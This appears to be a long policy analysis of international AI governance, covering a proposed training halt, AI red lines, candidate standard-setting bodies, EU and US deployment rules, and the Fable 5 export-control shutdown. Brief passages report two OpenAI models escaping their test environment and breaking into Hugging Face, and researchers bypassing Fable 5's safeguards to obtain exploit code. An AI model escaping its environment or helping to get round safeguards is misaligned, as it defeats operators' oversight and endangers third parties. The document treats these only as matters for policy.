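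The draft also restricts research, because the compute needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's run of 10^24 in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could complete the smaller run in a week. Members would therefore have to control or prohibit research on better AI chips, on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on training spread across unmonitored sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, could continue.

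States would introduce the agreement in phases, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits as political support grew. They could also phase in control of chips, for example by allowing 10 days for data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. But a slower schedule gives states more time to hide chips. The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include several years of success in alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

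### Objections to a halt

The most obvious objection is that states will not agree. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to agree, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. The draft can do little to bring this about. They reject waiting for clearer danger because nobody can say when a model will become dangerous. A later section covers treaties that bind only once a danger sign appears.

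Enforcement also depends on whether inspectors could find the chips, which a later section covers. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in 12 days, but would need 16 years to match the compute used for Grok 4. So a cheat could break the rule quickly but would not get near the frontier, as long as the research limits keep training from becoming much more efficient.

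A bigger problem is that the draft was designed for the models of 2025. It calls for a halt before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because after that governments would also have to control how people run existing models. METR estimates that AI probably accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that this point may already have come. If so, the draft needs much more intrusive controls than it contains.

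Critics also worry about concentration of power. A university in India would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to train a medium-sized model, and governments would track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give perhaps one to 10 people unrivaled power. They also suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency to prevent abuse. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is 30 years away, people would live with the surveillance for decades before it protected them.

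The authors accept that a halt would sacrifice useful AI abilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that people could keep using existing models and that work on specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue. That would preserve many of the benefits, but not those that depend on better general-purpose models. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends largely on the chance of catastrophe. A 10% chance of extinction would justify giving up a great deal, while someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 might reasonably prefer minimum standards.

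### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A separate campaign asked states to agree on prohibitions but left the choice of prohibitions to them. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, organized it, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines (limits that no AI system or user may cross) and robust means of enforcing them. At the launch, CeSIA (2025) argued that fragmented national efforts could not manage a borderless technology.

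That argument holds for some of the campaign's examples, such as AI that replicates itself without permission. It is weaker for others, such as social scoring, because a government that uses AI to score its own citizens mostly harms people under its own rule. That harm may be a good reason for a human rights treaty, but other countries can ban the practice at home without one.

The deadline left 15 months for an agreement with working enforcement, about a quarter of the time the EU needed for its AI Act. The organizers' timetable was more modest. They hoped states would endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, define them more clearly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and take steps toward treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

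The New Delhi declaration disappointed CeSIA, as the title of its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") shows. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The same month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

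In November, six countries and 10 companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Canadian version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models but relies on safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. The French version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), includes verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version does not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Later that month, Guterres asked states for a risk management framework within a year (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Even if they meet that request, the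 framework will come almost a year after the red lines deadline.

By early December 2026, states had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. The organizers can cite talks with diplomats from more than 20 countries, and six workshops whose participants repeatedly named the same six risk areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. But people who attend a workshop on red lines already tend to favor them, so their agreement is weak evidence of what governments would sign.

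### Turning a red line into a test

Governments can agree on a list of dangers more easily than on exactly what to prohibit. One of the campaign's examples would ban "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Many governments could support this because each can interpret it differently. It is unclear whether "uncontrolled" covers every open-weight release, or whether a model is "capable" if it shuts down one badly protected water plant in 1,000 attempts. Two honest inspectors could test the same model and disagree, so a state accused of a violation could always dispute the accusation. Developers would not know in advance what they were allowed to release.

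A testable version might read as follows:

> A developer may not publish a model's weights if the model takes over a simulated power or water network without human help in at least two of 20 attempts. Each attempt uses a different network and $10,000 of computing. Two AI institutes, at least one of them outside the developer's country, run the test on networks the developer has not seen, after removing the model's tendency to refuse.

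The numbers are illustrative, but they specify details that the original leaves open. The budget determines which attackers the rule covers. Removing refusals matters because users can remove them from an open-weight model. The pass mark determines which models pass. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five would fail the test 93% of the time, but a model that succeeds on one in 20 would fail only 26%.

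If governments consider one success in 20 attempts too dangerous, they can put the burden of proof on the developer. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, recommends this and says the proof could be rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. For example, a developer might have to show 59 attempts without a success. A model that succeeds one time in 20 would fail all 59 less than 5% of the time.

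Some dangers cannot be tested directly. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and no laboratory could safely test for that capability. Their draft therefore treats unauthorized training above its compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors can measure compute, but the limits will sometimes ban a large, harmless model or allow a small, dangerous one.

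## Choosing the body that sets the standard

Somebody has to set the numbers in the previous section's hacking test, such as the pass mark and the attacker's budget, and update them as models improve. Whoever does this has to understand frontier models, work quickly and have enough standing for governments to accept the result. Several existing bodies have one or two of these qualities, but none has all three.

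### Four jobs that proposals run together

People who call for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, often want one organization to do several jobs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), divides these jobs among four possible bodies: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative to widen access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos (2023), sorts earlier proposals into seven models, which also include building political agreement, coordinating national policies and responding to emergencies.

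The four most important jobs for a deployment standard are assessing the science, setting the standard, inspecting, and distributing benefits. Some of these are easier to combine in one body than others.

Assessing the science should probably stay separate from setting the standard. If a finding automatically tightened a rule, companies and governments would lobby the scientists about it. Climate change is handled in the same way, with one body reporting on warming and states negotiating emissions under a separate convention.

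A body that sets standards benefits from also doing the inspections, because inspectors discover which parts of a standard are vague. The IAEA does both for nuclear material. But inspectors of frontier models would handle model weights and hacking tools, and an organization of 190 states would struggle to keep those secret. The full membership could therefore debate the standard while a small, vetted staff ran the tests.

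An agency can also combine inspections with benefits. The IAEA, for example, helps its members use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. The help gives states a reason to accept inspectors. But an agency that promotes a technology may play down its risks. Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Giving each job its own staff and budget would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

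### The candidates

| Body | Members | Technical skill | Speed | Binding force | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the Panel; the Dialogue is open to all UN states | High on the Panel | One report and one meeting a year | None | The widest |
| Network of AI institutes | 10 founding members, without China | The highest for frontier models | Months | None | Narrow |
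| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | High, but mostly on management and software quality | About three years per standard | None until a law or contract requires the standard | Broad, though company staff do much of the drafting |
| ITU | 194 states | High on telecommunications | Months to years | Binding on radio use, voluntary on AI | Wide |
| OECD and G7 Hiroshima process | Mostly rich democracies | Moderate | Months for a code of conduct | None | Limited outside the membership |
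| Council of Europe convention | European states and others that choose to join | Legal more than technical | No ratifications four years after talks began | Binding once in force | Strong among democracies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Unproven | One year from proposal to signature | Unclear | Strongest in developing countries |
| A new agency | For its founders to decide | It could recruit experts | Probably years | Possible | Depends on who gets votes |

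The UN has the best claim to speak for everyone. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres announced the appointment of the Panel's 40 experts. According to the United Nations, they serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments, companies and the UN itself. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that the Panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt. In November, the Panel published a brief on helping countries test AI in their own languages, in which models can be less safe.

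The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI. But neither body can require a company or a state to do anything. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that these initiatives cannot lead to binding rules, and that the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

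The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also has nearly universal membership and decades of experience writing technical standards. Its treaty on the use of radio frequencies is binding, while its recommendations on other subjects are voluntary. The ITU knows how to make networks work together, but has little experience testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

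ISO and the IEC, two federations of national standards bodies, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organization should manage AI risks, and auditors can certify that an organization follows it. The standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do. A typical standard also takes three years, which is very slow for this subject. At the middle rate of METR's trend, the length of task that models can complete doubles about eight times in that time.

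ISO/IEC standards still have a legal advantage that those of other voluntary bodies mostly lack. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that wrote an ISO test for AI models into law could therefore defend the law more easily in a trade dispute.

Government AI institutes employ people who test frontier models. The founding members of their network in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have jointly tested models in several languages and compared ways of testing AI agents. They can change a method in months because no parliament has to approve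 the change. However, institutes often depend on a developer's goodwill to test a model before release, and the network cannot delay the release.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD now collects companies' reports on how they follow it. Twenty organizations published the first reports in April 2025. The reports make companies easier to compare, but each company reports on its own conduct and nobody checks the reports for accuracy.

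*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) says that negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention began in spring 2022 and that countries outside the Council can join. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed by August 2026 and none had ratified. The parties could in principle add a protocol on dangerous models later, but China took no part in the negotiations and would be unlikely to join a treaty about democracy.

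### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest candidate and the only one China designed. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in Chinese diplomacy from infrastructure and technical standards toward remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight states that joined the original 29 soon after the July signing: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

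According to Magliveras, WAICO will have a Council, where every member has a seat, and a Secretariat. It deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and aligning members' governance rules and technical standards, but not inspection. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could issue legally binding principles without a further treaty. But its functions are described in terms of aligning and coordinating, so a member that disliked a principle could argue that it had never agreed to be bound.

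The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could begin with three members. Two would then make a quorum, and Magliveras points out that a single vote could carry a decision, though only if the other state present abstained. If all 38 founding members ratify, at least 26 must attend a Council meeting for a quorum. If the Council cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 26 states voting, 18 could adopt a standard, fewer than half of the members.

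Members will pay according to contribution classes borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. The Council can also accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments, provided the money does not distort the organization's aims. Accepting company money would be a problem for a body that set tests for AI models, because the companies able to give the most would be those whose models were tested.

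WAICO's aims also differ from those of a safety regulator. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as an infrastructure and capacity initiative for the Global South that runs alongside the UN's work, with no major Western democracy among the founders. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and considers it an open question whether WAICO will spread standards that China writes. For now, WAICO is better placed to help countries apply a standard than to write one for American models.

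### A comparison of fifteen institutions

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how WAICO differs from its rivals. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In June 2026, before the agreement was signed, the team compared the plans for WAICO with 14 other institutions and documents, chosen to represent Western bodies, the UN, regional groups in the Global South and Chinese initiatives.

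They read each one's public texts and recorded who may join. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state, and emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries runs from 0 to 2. Formalization gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored each text's emphasis on seven principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores:

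orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result can range from −2 to +3. The table gives their scores for WAICO and seven others.

| Institution or document | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
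| UN Dialogue and Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| OECD AI Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no established international body is open to every state, without a test of the state's values, and centers its agenda on development. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative, which is a declaration, meet all three conditions. None of the eight Western bodies in the full set scored 2 for development, while six of the other seven did. This plausibly explains WAICO's appeal, since it offers developing countries something that the bodies with the most expertise have mostly neglected.

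The orientation score is less useful for choosing a standard-setter, because it treats safety and development as opposites. A body that gave full weight to both and ignored the other three principles would score 0, the same as a body that ignored all five. WAICO is also unique by only a narrow margin. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and has the same development score, and half a point more on one principle would put it level with China's initiative.

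A founding statement is weak evidence of how a body will behave because it can promise everyone what they want, while a negotiated treaty shows what states were willing to accept. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they have not yet formally tested whether other coders would give the same scores. Another weakness is that a body's formalization score can rise before it has done anything. WAICO has not yet acted, but its score would now rise from 1 to 4 or 5 because the July agreement provides for a charter, a secretariat, voting rules, a defined membership and a way to divide the costs.

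The study made three predictions that can now be checked against the July signing: WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries, entry would carry no political condition, and few members would belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group that ties membership to human rights and democratic values. All three have held so far. SESEC lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Any state may apply, though the Council has to approve. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear to belong to the Global Partnership as well. But these were easy predictions, because reports of which regions China had invited were already circulating. The two camps also overlap, since Kenya helped found both WAICO and the network of AI institutes.

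### What older agencies had that AI lacks

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for assessing the science. Its volunteer scientists assess published research rather than doing new research for it, and governments then approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it hard to dismiss later. The process works because climate research is mostly public and changes little in the five to seven years between full assessments. Neither is true of AI. The UN Panel can deal with the speed by reporting every year, but it can do little about secrecy unless governments require companies to show it their evidence. Even METR, after studying Anthropic, could not publish some of the company's evidence.

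According to Hatz, scholars discuss the IAEA more than any other model for inspections. The agency can count nuclear material, which is physical, scarce and radioactive. Chips are harder to detect, and copying a model's weights has no close nuclear equivalent. Hatz also lists the agency's difficulties with enforcement, the large role of private companies in AI, and the lack of a shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima. Most works in the review that examine the IAEA conclude that states should not simply copy it.

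An AI agency could start with modest powers, as the IAEA did. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty that obliged most countries to accept inspection of all their nuclear material took effect only in 1970. When political conditions allowed strong inspections, the agency already had trained staff.

Civil aviation is a better guide to setting standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, keeps the rules for aircraft, pilots and airports in annexes to its founding treaty. Its Council can adopt or revise an annex by a two-thirds vote. The change then takes effect unless a majority of member states object, and a state that does not comply must tell ICAO how its rules differ. Parliaments therefore do not have to ratify each revision. A standard for AI models needs a similar process, because a pass mark would soon be useless if changing it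 required a new treaty.

ICAO's rules work partly because a country can refuse airlines from another country whose safety checks it distrusts, which gives airlines that want foreign routes a strong reason to comply. Crashes are also hard to hide. A government can shut an online AI service out of its market in the same way, and President Macron of France suggested in November that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain market access. But with an open-weight model there is often no company to shut out, so ICAO's method can cover only part of the problem.

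CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a model for shared research, but it sets no standards for anyone else. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the largest accelerators alone, and because the results had no obvious military or commercial use and could be published. Advanced AI has military and commercial uses, and a few companies can already pay for it themselves. A joint laboratory working on methods for testing AI would come closer to CERN's conditions, since countries that compete over models could still benefit from the same measurements.

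### How a new agency could divide the votes

If no existing body is good enough, states could create a new one. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists the main choices: how many members to admit and how similar they should be, what the organization covers, whether votes carry equal weight, and whether decisions need a majority, a larger majority or unanimity.

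The hardest choice is how to distribute votes. If each state has one vote, countries with no AI industry could write rules for the few that have one, and the United States would probably stay out. If votes depend on computing power, the states that create the risk would also judge it, and countries that bear much of the harm would have no say.

The international agencies for nuclear energy and aviation offer models for a compromise. Every member of the IAEA has a vote in its general conference, but the smaller board that runs the agency reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. ICAO's Council reserves some seats for states of chief importance in air transport and others for regions that would otherwise lack representation. An AI agency could guarantee seats to the United States and China, reserve others for regions, and require a two-thirds majority to change a test.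 Either power might still insist on a veto, which a guaranteed seat would not provide.

Setting up a new agency also takes time. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into being 43 months later. States signed the aviation treaty in December 1944, and ICAO opened 28 months after that. Both took longer than the 20 months available in the middle case of the earlier worked example. But the governments at the aviation conference also signed an interim agreement, and a provisional organization was running within six months. The interim agreement may be the most useful precedent for AI, because it allowed technical work to begin before the treaty was in force.

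### One body or several

There is an older dispute about whether to concentrate this work in one body. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined it in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). Guey and colleagues summarize the paper as concluding that fragmentation has costs but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt.

A central body would make it harder for developers to shop around for easy rules. If WAICO and the network of AI institutes each published a hacking test, and one was much easier to pass, developers would seek the easier certificate, and any country that accepted it would weaken protection for everyone else. A single body would also be cheaper for small countries, which cannot send experts to eight sets of meetings. At the Barbados summit in November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often have no chance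 to give their view of the rules that affect them.

The first argument for having several bodies is that it is hard to get every state to agree. Suppose that each state independently has a 98% chance of accepting a strict test. The chance of unanimous agreement would then be 82% for a group of 10, 46% for a group of 38, and 2% for all 193 UN members. Real governments follow allies and trade favors, so these figures exaggerate the effect. But they show why large bodies that decide by consensus tend to settle for vague texts. Majority voting avoids this problem, but outvoted states may leave, and for AI they might include one of the states whose participation matters most.

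A central body also leaves no ready substitute if its founders design it badly or one great power blocks it, because no other forum has the staff or the habit of working on the problem. With several bodies, a government that gives up on one can turn to another. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which analyzed 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, favors cooperation in specific areas over a comprehensive agreement on broad principles, because practical successes can build support for further cooperation.

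Banking shows that regulators can share a standard without a strong central organization. The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions to agree on how much capital banks should hold. It has no legal authority, so its members put the rules into their own laws, as do many countries outside the Committee. But members sometimes delay or dilute the rules, and the Committee can do little to stop them.

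The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because countries can share a standard without giving all the work to one organization. A hacking test needs the same pass mark everywhere, but different organizations could assess the science, write the test, run it and train testers in poorer countries. Institutes could draft and update the test, ISO/IEC could turn the stable parts into a formal standard, and a UN meeting could endorse it. Existing bodies could start this work, but somebody would still have to settle disputes over the pass mark, and none of them has that authority.

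### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On November 23, 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to fill some of these gaps. News reports differ on what he requested. The Express Tribune quotes him as calling on states to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework" with independent and credible oversight. allAfrica, which carries the UN's own news report, quotes him as asking them only to begin discussions on one, which a government could do without agreeing to a framework.

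The UN's report lists six elements. The table matches each with the existing body that comes closest to providing it.

| Element | Closest existing body | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | G7 Hiroshima process | Agreement beyond mostly Western countries |
| Common approaches to testing | Network of AI institutes | China's participation |
| Clear safeguards and standards | ISO/IEC | Limits for dangerous abilities and a faster procedure |
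| Basic transparency requirements | OECD | A duty to report, and somebody to check the reports |
| Independent evaluation and oversight | None | Guaranteed access to models before release |
| Support so that every country can take part | WAICO | Money and working programs |

Oversight is the largest gap. The Scientific Panel is independent but does not examine particular models. The AI institutes do, but they belong to governments whose companies compete, so China would have little reason to trust an American institute's verdict, and the United States little reason to trust a Chinese one. One solution is for institutes from rival countries to test the same model together. The section on compliance considers how inspectors could do this without exposing secrets.

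Guterres told the Security Council the next day that states should use the Dialogue and the Panel to build cooperation, Xinhua reports. This would require new instructions from the General Assembly. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs instead of a negotiated text, so states would have to set up a separate negotiation or give the Dialogue the power to hold one. The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in 2027, which leaves little time before the deadline.

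A year is probably too short to write and agree on tests. Apart from WAICO's founding agreement, none of the rules in the earlier table of lead times reached signature or adoption in less than three years. A year may be long enough to agree on a short political text setting out which body does each job, who pays for it and when the first common test is due. Even that would require the United States to change its position. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the United States argued at the July Dialogue that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

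Guterres also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants in Bridgetown asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, and that Guterres wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Sharing incident reports may be the easiest first step, since a state can do it without letting anyone inspect a model. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and in late November states had not chosen the successor who would have to carry the proposal through.

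## Writing a deployment standard that can be tested and revised

Whichever body takes on the job will have to specify which models the standard covers, how testers examine them and what happens when a model fails. Companies already have templates for much of this. An example framework from METR (2025) starts with identifying risks and goes on to testing, safeguards, monitoring after release and reports on each model. A standard for whole countries also has to specify which companies it binds and who can stop a release.

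### The parts of a standard

A standard can use training compute, measured ability or company size to determine what it covers. The EU AI Act uses compute. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so carries the heaviest duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 4 above that threshold and Kimi K2.5, which is about as capable, below it. The European Commission can add a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but only after someone has noticed it.

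Measured ability is a more direct sign of risk, but it isn't known until the model has been tested. Company size is easy to check, and using it spares start-ups. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, reserves its heavier duties for developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. A sensible standard would use compute or a short public benchmark to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what their developers must do.

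The next choice is which uses count as deployment. Most rules apply only from release, so they leave out models that only the developer's staff use. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement") (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A standard could add an earlier checkpoint, such as the day a developer first lets a new model work on the company's code and networks. Companies would probably resist, because inspectors would see unfinished products.

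Testers have to measure both what a model can do with its safeguards removed and how hard the safeguards are to get past. The developer knows the model best but wants it to pass the tests. AI institutes do not have that conflict of interest, but they are small. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, as Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

A standard should also tie each result to a required safeguard. The hacking test sketched earlier could have three levels, again with illustrative numbers:

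| Successful attacks in 20 attempts | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Publish the weights or sell access |
| 2 to 9 | Sell access online with filters and monitoring, but not publish the weights |
| 10 or more | Give access only to vetted defenders, and protect the weights from theft |

Anthropic made a similar distinction in June 2026, when it released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A standard therefore has to measure how much legitimate work the safeguards block as well as how many attacks they miss, because otherwise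 a developer could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

Somebody then has to decide whether the model may go on sale. Leaving this to the developer is quick, but a developer racing competitors has reasons to be lenient. Requiring a regulator to approve every model in advance can prevent harm but may delay useful products for months. A power to withdraw models after release avoids that delay, but it works only for models offered as online services.

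Developers report incidents after release, so the standard has to define an incident carefully. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, meaning products set up for some use, and not for the models inside them. A developer could therefore argue that a model's misbehavior in a laboratory is not an incident.

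### The European gate

The AI Act requires every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models must also address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

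Those duties are general, so independent experts wrote a more detailed guide, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission notes that the safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Code is optional, and a company can prove in another way that it meets the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act.

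A company that follows the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The law firm BCLP says the company must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The company must hire outside evaluators too, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exemption could excuse the companies that most need outside scrutiny.

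The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum is €600 million. Three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after further incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

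These requirements do not create a licensing system, because a company that has sent its report does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from developers. But the chapter lets each developer define how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

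### The American gate and the June shutdown

The American arrangement began as voluntary. President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

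The 30 days were a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and its successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days later, on September 1. With a 90-day review, the government could still have been testing one model when the next was ready.

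Ten days after the order, the government turned to export controls, a much stronger tool. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12 to impose them on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreigners from using either model. The company had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

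The reason was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat. But officials could not know on June 12 how far the bypass went, and shutting down an online service is easy to reverse.

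The controls were still a poor substitute for a deployment standard, because they depended on the user's nationality and not on what the model could do. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal would have been free to use the model. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new frontier releases (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

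Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

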